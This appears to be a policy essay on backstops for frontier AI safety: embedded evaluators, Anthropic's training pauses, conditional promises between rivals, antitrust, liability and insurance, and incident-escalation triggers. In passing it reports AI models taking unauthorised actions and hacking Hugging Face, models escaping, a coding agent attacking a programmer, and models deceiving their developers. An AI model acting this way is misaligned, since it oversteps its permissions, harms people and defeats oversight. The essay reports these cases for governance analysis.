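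Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting them in September, whatever its rivals did. They are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them with supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators had started work by the end of November.

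The comparison is fair on access, but a bank supervisor works for an agency that can close the bank, while an embedded evaluator is there only with the developer's permission. Even so, an embedded evaluator can make cosmetic compliance much riskier, because someone who reads internal records is far more likely to discover imitation safeguards than someone who tests a finished model. In the earlier example, a developer chose real safeguards only if the chance of discovery was above 0.35.

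The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can publish what they find. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic has since promised that the reviewers of its risk reports may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But a full review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if Anthropic redacts important parts of a report on a model that it has classed as "highly capable".

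### Two pauses without a promise

Anthropic has held back training at least twice since it removed its promise to pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test. OpenAI had already disclosed its own pause.

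Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during the pause. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. This is better than a fixed end date because engineers could return to their own projects only by finishing the safety work.

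In November Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting. According to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety projects. Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that it also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones.

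Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much this will slow AI down, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

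The six-week figure is so small because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving algorithms, refining existing models and running smaller experiments, so the delayed run should start from a better position in January than it would have in November. Waiting before using new models in research slows the feedback loop itself, because each improvement takes longer to contribute to the next. The estimates model a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty around similar figures for a longer wait. The ranking of the two measures is more believable than the exact number of days.

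Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still barely change when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. The delay is better justified as time to secure one model, and its value will depend on what the reassigned staff achieve.

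The pause is also hard for outsiders to check. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by looking at the training schedule. They could also report whether the safety work was finished in January. That matters because Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, but hasn't published a standard for deciding.

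Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). We can infer little about the cause from one day's trading in a volatile stock, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will automatically punish a company for a short delay.

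### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that won't stop alone may still stop if others do. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both delay and 1 if both race, while a developer that delays alone gets 0 and its rival gets 2. If a developer expects its rival to delay with probability r, delaying is worth 3r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Delaying is better when r is above one half, so a rival's promise to delay is enough if the developer believes the rival will probably keep it.

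If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3r, which is always more than the 3r from delaying. Each developer then prefers to race, whatever it expects the other to do. Developers who think the race will have one lasting winner are in this situation. A promise to delay helps them only if each can quickly see the other break it and respond, or if an outsider can punish whoever breaks it.

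Anthropic's current policy contains three conditional promises:

- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards overall, and delay until it can.
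- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In these promises, "highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it has been hard to make precise. The definition may soon matter, because METR, an independent evaluation group that looked at the company's internal data, estimated in November that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. The policy covers overall capability and uses a different baseline, but METR's measure is close enough that Anthropic should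 explain whether the definition has been met.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed the policy's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often, the weaker safeguards stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strict ones.

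Two companies with policies like the new one could each wait indefinitely for the other, so someone has to supply the evidence that triggers their promises. Evaluators embedded at every frontier developer could supply it if they were free to tell a company's rivals whether it had met an agreed standard. This may turn out to be the evaluators' most important use, and it gives Anthropic a practical reason to want them at OpenAI and Google as well.

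### Reputation, staff and suppliers

Amodei's other hope is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The pressure is strongest when it comes from the leading company, but he acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

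Safety frameworks did spread this way to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. Governments helped, though, since the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied came from companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not kept it.

The study also shows that best practices have spread little between companies. A company that copied the strongest provision on each criterion from any of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. This would be feasible in most cases, because another company has already written the provision. Companies seem to gain much more reputation from having a framework than from what it contains, presumably because a job candidate or customer can easily see that a framework exists but would have to read dozens of pages to judge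 it.

Staff know more than the public and are harder to replace than most customers. Their greatest success came in November 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could destroy the company's value by leaving. The episode shows how much leverage employees have, and that they won't necessarily use it to support the people whose job is oversight.

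Staff letters have achieved less when employees used them to ask for restraint. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's two limits on military use, but OpenAI signed its own military contract. Threatening to resign is much more powerful than signing a letter, but employees who leave give up pay and shares, and a rival that cares less about safety may gladly hire them.

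Employees can also act as informants. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies in an open letter to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticising a company over risks. Anthropic's policy now rules out such agreements where they would stop people from raising safety concerns, and lets staff report breaches anonymously. In July 2026, however, Anthropic narrowed access to its unredacted risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information is sensitive. As a result, fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

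Suppliers could apply more immediate pressure than staff or customers. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it, and Google also competes with it. A cloud contract could let the supplier suspend a large training run if an auditor found that the developer's safeguards had failed. This would work as a backstop because the supplier controls computing power the developer can't do without, and could act before the model is finished.

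No major supplier has publicly adopted such a clause, and suppliers have little commercial incentive to do so. The supplier would lose revenue, and the developer could move work to another provider, as Anthropic can because it uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Unless the main suppliers all adopted the same conditions, the strictest would mostly lose business, but a joint decision to refuse a customer would raise serious questions under competition law. Suppliers can still affect a developer through what they find out, as when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export controls.

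### Antitrust

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A company may delay its own model, explain why and hope that others follow. But if it and its rivals agree to delay, they are jointly limiting what customers can buy, and a court may treat the agreement much like a cartel. Plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing was unsafe.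 They would have a better case for sharing information about jailbreaks or setting common test methods, which can improve products without reducing how many reach the market.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are usually not enough by themselves. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. But the suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, because cautious lawyers will now advise executives to say less to one another.

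This matters most for conditional promises. A company can decide on its own to publish a policy of matching rivals' safeguards. But if a second company responded by promising to delay whenever the first did, a plaintiff could describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. Promises that fit together more precisely would solve the developers' problem better, but they would also look more like an agreement.

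Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, and in his September essay he wrote that some useful coordination would need government support. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Each has a point, because developers can share test results and host evaluators now, but they can't safely agree on a date before which nobody will start a training run.

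A waiver that lets companies discuss when to release models could also let them use the same meetings to protect their profits or to agree on standards that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging safety information. It would do less for a joint delay, because private plaintiffs could still sue even if officials promised not to prosecute.

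The Defense Production Act already offers a middle course. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials used this power during the pandemic to help companies coordinate medical supplies. A similar agreement on frontier AI could cover a single subject, such as when developers may start training runs above a certain size, with officials present and an expiry date. It would need an administration that wanted a slowdown. A White House statement of support would not be enough, because informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law.

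## Can liability and insurance serve as the backstop?

A developer that drops a safety promise often pays nothing until somebody is hurt. The victims can then sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. This backstop doesn't need a regulator to act first. The preferred arrangement is that the developer takes reasonable care, the trigger is an injury followed by a lawsuit, and the consequence is damages.

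Under negligence, the usual rule, victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing harm of 500, and a filter costing 4 would halve that chance. The filter prevents an expected loss of 5, so leaving it out is negligent. A developer without the filter expects to pay 2% of 500, or 10, while one that installs it owes nothing.

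In practice, courts mostly compare a company with its industry's best practices, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. That is a weak test if the whole industry is careless. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, and one that owns too little to pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Suppose the developer in the example is worth 50. An accident would bankrupt it, and the victims would recover at most 50 of their 500. Leaving out the filter costs the owners an expected 2% of 50, or 1, and they won't spend 4 to avoid that.

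Under negligence, the filter would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than 200. Under strict liability, the developer would have to be worth more than 400, because a developer that used the filter would still owe damages for the remaining accidents.

How far this applies to frontier developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, but smaller start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed if investors had put in more money. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public and is in a stronger position. But much of an AI company's value comes from the profit investors expect its future models to make, and that value could disappear after a catastrophe. *Don't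 Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any company could pay.

### Harm that is hard to prove or undo

If a terrorist consulted a chatbot while making a weapon, victims suing the chatbot's developer would have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the chatbot's help. This would be hard to prove because the terrorist may also have used textbooks and another company's model. The developer would argue that the terrorist's crime caused the harm, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs.

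The Hugging Face hack was much easier to trace, since OpenAI admitted its models were responsible. But the models touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be modest. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by September 2026. CSIS thinks Hugging Face had little leverage because the companies had no contract. However, tort law doesn't require a contract, and a court could order OpenAI to hand over the log.

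Weil would have courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. If one escape in 20 led to harm of 500, a court could charge the developer 25 for every escape. Even the company worth 50 could pay that, but not the 500 it would owe after a catastrophe. This makes economic sense, but judges would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, which would keep awards small when the near miss did almost no damage. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

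Damages come too late for the worst outcomes. Weil accepts that some catastrophes could leave the courts unable to function, so even unlimited liability would deter too little.

### What courts and insurers are doing

CSIS reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Such cases could establish what care a developer owes its users, but they will do less to establish what it owes people who don't use its products.

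Anthropic's largest known legal bill so far is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of insurance for AI risks in October 2025. An insurer that covers so little of a developer's risk has little reason to supervise the developer.

Most insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. By 2026 more than 60 American insurance groups had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies, and regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used could be enough to exclude a claim. Other insurers want only the option to exclude AI. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

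Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires customers to pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think a proper market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks, and point out that existing policies pay some AI claims. CSIS worries about how long that will take, because the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

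A business that relies on old, vaguely worded policies may not learn what they cover until after it faces a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Businesses that use AI also can't pass much of the cost back to the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit most of its liability to a business customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't stop people who never agreed to those terms from suing OpenAI directly.

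The EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026. The directive makes producers strictly liable for defects, and courts may presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This would help victims in cases like the terrorist's chatbot, if they could show the model was defective. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

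### Who sets the standard?

Lawmakers could combine liability with other rules in at least three ways.

| Design | Who sets the standard | What a developer faces if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alongside regulation | A regulator sets a minimum, and a court decides after an accident whether it was enough | Damages, even if it obeyed the regulator |
| Safe harbour | Private bodies that the government authorises | Loss of its certificate and its protection from lawsuits |
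| Mutual insurer | An insurer that the developers own | Higher premiums or no cover |

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation takes the first approach to severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, so a developer that knows of a danger the regulator missed still has a reason to fix it. But the blueprint never defines "severe risk", as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, so developers can't tell which harms the term covers.

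Regulation and liability together still leave the judgment-proof problem, which Weil would address with compulsory insurance. Suppose the developer worth 50 had to buy cover for the full 500. A fair premium would be 10 without the filter and 5 with it, so installing the filter for 4 would save money. The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, since its expected loss without insurance is only 1. The insurer must also be able to check that the filter works. If it can't, and charges every developer the same premium, the insurance gives them no reason to install the filter.

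The safe harbour grew out of an idea that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first published in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments choose the outcomes they want, such as a reasonably low accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

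*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making oversight by private bodies optional. A developer that met a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ordinary liability would be the backstop for developers that did not take part.

This gives the private body only as much leverage as the lawsuits would have had. The developer worth 50 expects to lose 1 to lawsuits, so it would spend at most 1 to qualify for protection and would not pay 4 for the filter. Ball's offer would appeal most to rich companies that lawsuits already deter, and least to the companies that most need another incentive.

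Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own examiners, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against examiners competing to be lenient, and a government could withdraw a lenient examiner's licence. But the government would need enough expertise to notice the leniency, and its lack of expertise was a main reason for using private bodies. Hadfield and Clark would have governments judge private regulators by results. That works for fraud, which is common enough to count, but a government can't wait for catastrophes to judge a regulator of catastrophic risks.

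State legislators have proposed different degrees of liability protection for certified AI developers. A California bill that would have shielded them from tort liability failed in 2026. Ohio's bill, still in committee in August, would presume that a certified company was not liable unless there was clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027, and a certificate will count only as evidence in court. Connecticut's approach is the safest of the three because a court can still find a certified company negligent.

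### An insurer the developers own

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its policyholders. In September 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposed one for frontier developers. The mutual would enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. The article argues that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Its three writers, Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, work at AIUC, which sells standards, audits and liability cover for AI agents (Fortune, 2025), so they have a commercial interest in insurance becoming part of AI governance.

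Trout's 2025 paper, researched before Trout moved to AIUC, describes how a government could bring about such a mutual. The law would require only the leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover each, for named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's judgment. If the developers didn't form a mutual, the government would make insurers create a joint pool with much higher premiums, a threat known as a penalty default.

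The mutual's leverage would come from the legal requirement, because a developer that couldn't get cover would have to stop, whereas it could leave a voluntary scheme. Mutuals also tend to prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to share what they know and to press careless members to improve. Many of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way even though they compete fiercely, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

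A related proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company can't pay. Five developers worth 50 each could then pay 250 towards a harm of 500. The careless company's incentives wouldn't change, since it would lose 50 with or without joint liability. The other four would have a reason to stop it, but they would need a way to do so, such as a mutual insurer's power to inspect members and raise their premiums.

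Trout acknowledges that a single insurer for the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping industry practice undemanding if courts judge negligence by that practice. Strict liability removes this incentive, which is a good reason to adopt it once insurance is compulsory, even though it deters an uninsured, judgment-proof company less than negligence liability does. It would not make the insurer's members less optimistic about their own models.

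### The government as insurer of last resort

Private insurers avoid covering disasters that could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses this problem for nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) for terrorist attacks. A similar scheme for AI would pay victims, whereas the federal loan guarantees that OpenAI's finance chief discussed in 2025 would have protected lenders.

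| | Price-Anderson | TRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The reactor site's private insurance, up to $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20% of its annual premiums in the lines covered |
| Who pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $166 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total | The government pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20%, if losses across the industry exceed $200 million |
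| Cap | Operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay further compensation | $100 billion a year for insurers and government together |
| Advance charge for the upper layer | None, since operators pay after an accident | None, though the government can recover money later through surcharges |

CSIS prefers the nuclear model because the industry's money is at risk before the government's. It cites an industry report from July 2026 that suggests roughly $500 million of private insurance for AI, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With about five frontier developers, a $20 billion pool would need $4 billion from each. They could probably afford this, but the company that caused the disaster might be bankrupt when its share fell due. A fault in a popular AI model could also harm thousands of businesses at once, so the losses could be harder to handle than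 those from a reactor accident, which happens in one place.

### Does cover make companies safer?

The nuclear record is encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the reactors, employs engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Its ratings broadly match those of the nuclear regulator. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better. The industry layer may also have helped, as Reddy argues that operators set up their own safety institute partly because one company's negligence could cost them all money. But nuclear plants also had a strict public regulator, so the record can't be credited to insurance alone.

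TRIA's record is worse. The industry report that CSIS cites calls the scheme a subsidy in practice and points to evidence of moral hazard (people taking less care when someone else bears the loss). The government charges nothing in advance for its share, so there is no discount on it for a safer building. Trout expects the worst incentives from public compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate, such as the American oil spill fund, with its flat tax per barrel.

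Private insurers can fail at this too. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, rarely enforced strict security requirements and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for rare disasters such as leaking storage tanks tended to make them more careful. That supports Trout's plan to insure a few developers against catastrophes instead of requiring small policies from everyone.

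Insurers also have to think of a danger before they can price it. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. An AI insurer could overlook a new kind of failure in the same way, particularly if developers restrict access to their best models.

Even a well-known danger may have little effect on the premium if it is large enough. An insurer with $20 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $16 trillion one, so it is judgment-proof as well. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while public regulators would still oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. A government that promised to cover losses from those risks could also charge developers in advance according to how risky their work was,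 but it would have the same trouble estimating the risk as private insurers.

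## What should set a backstop off, and who should decide?

Insurers and governments both struggle to estimate how dangerous a frontier model is. A backstop therefore needs a trigger that someone can check without settling that question, such as a date or an amount of computing power. Any such trigger is a proxy for the danger and can stop tracking what lawmakers care about, which an article from LawAI calls "governance misspecification". The rule then restricts harmless activity, misses harmful activity, or both.

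### Five triggers

| Trigger | What it detects | How it goes out of date | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Lateness | The technology changes before the date arrives | Lobby for a postponement |
| Training compute | A large training run | Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve | Stay just below the limit, or shift computing to stages the rule doesn't count |
| Measured capability | What a model does in a test | Models outgrow the tests, and new dangers have none | Test less |
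| Incident | Something that has already gone wrong | New kinds of failure don't fit the list | Avoid looking, or class the incident as minor |
| Developer's size or spending | Who is likely to build the most capable models | Dangerous capabilities spread to smaller companies | Split spending among several companies |

A date is the easiest trigger to verify, but it doesn't indicate danger. It suits duties such as finishing a standard or hiring an auditor.

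A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so officials can step in before the model exists. But a compute limit can quickly become outdated, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept passing the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, as LawAI recounts, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this type of limit until 2006.

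The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in many AI proposals faces similar pressure. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that capability now depends on more than training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which does better the longer it works on a question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, much as computer buyers built clusters. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data, and each answer could give developers a way to stay below the threshold.

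Regulators can respond by updating the limit, but this can be slow. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered its chips to comply and kept selling there. The Commerce Department did not ban the altered chips until October 2023. The commerce secretary promised to control any further redesign "the very next day".

Measured capabilities are a more direct sign of danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer will avoid looking for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings it under regulation. A law could weaken that incentive by requiring tests and treating untested models as dangerous (a "penalty default"). Testers may still disagree. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while independent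 tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Whether a trigger based on the pace of progress had been met would have depended on whose figures the law used.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This covers dangers that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but the law can already treat companies under common control as one. The more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no good answer.

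Spending is a good way to decide which developers to watch, so a law could use it to determine who must test, report and admit inspectors. It can't show when to stop a developer, so the law could use capabilities and incidents to decide when officials may halt a model. Compute could give officials early notice of a large training run. If the compute threshold went out of date, they would lose some warning but could still halt a model.

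LawAI also recommends regular reviews, quick updates and a statement of the rule's purpose in the text. A 1992 American law on digital music copying shows why stating the purpose could matter. Congress excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court followed the wording, though it acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". An explicit instruction to interpret the law by its purpose might have helped. Reviews are less dependable, because agencies often treat them as a formality.

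### Eight criteria and ten incidents

An incident seems a more objective trigger than a forecast, because something has already happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether written criteria pick out the incidents that matter. They drew on AI law and on older systems in health, finance and nuclear safety to write eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

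1. **Causation:** was AI a cause?
2. **Scope:** does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, nobody has to confirm any harm.
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
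5. **Harm:** does the harm fit a recognised category and reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that others share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten incidents, using the evidence available at different times.

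| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A platform for AI agents exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
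| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI didn't cause the harm |
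| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

They also varied the facts of each incident to see when the result would change. These facts included the number of countries affected, whether the developer's data was available, and whether the victims were especially vulnerable.

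The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harm that builds up gradually. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine those scores. The assessors escalated both cases only by judging many small harms together, so a different team might have reached another result. The assessors also wrote the criteria and chose the ten cases, so the results can't show how often the criteria would be right.

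Two of the discarded cases show how much the order of the questions matters. The ricin plot apparently failed the causation test, so its connection to a weapon never counted. The school shooting also failed that test, but a national regulator would want to know about a developer that ignores its own warnings. A domestic backstop would need a separate trigger for a company's failure to act.

Gomez and colleagues found four similar weaknesses in existing law. The first is requiring confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But the developer can see only the theft, not what the thief does afterwards. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The only provision in SB 53 that applies without confirmed harm is the one on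 models that deceive their developers.

Another weakness is judging incidents one at a time, whereas European financial rules require firms to group computer failures that share a cause. Some legal thresholds are hard to apply. One test in the EU AI Act is whether an incident infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer can't easily check in a crisis. SB 53 instead uses numbers but sets them high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a breach that harmed 10,000 users less severely could fall outside it. The European financial rules use several moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or more than 24 hours of disruption.

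The last weakness is that a trigger for continuous harm, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, would be either permanently on or permanently off. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. Developers would need to use common definitions and report continuously before this could be done for AI. The normal level would also need scrutiny, because a company with a bad record would otherwise be allowed more harm.

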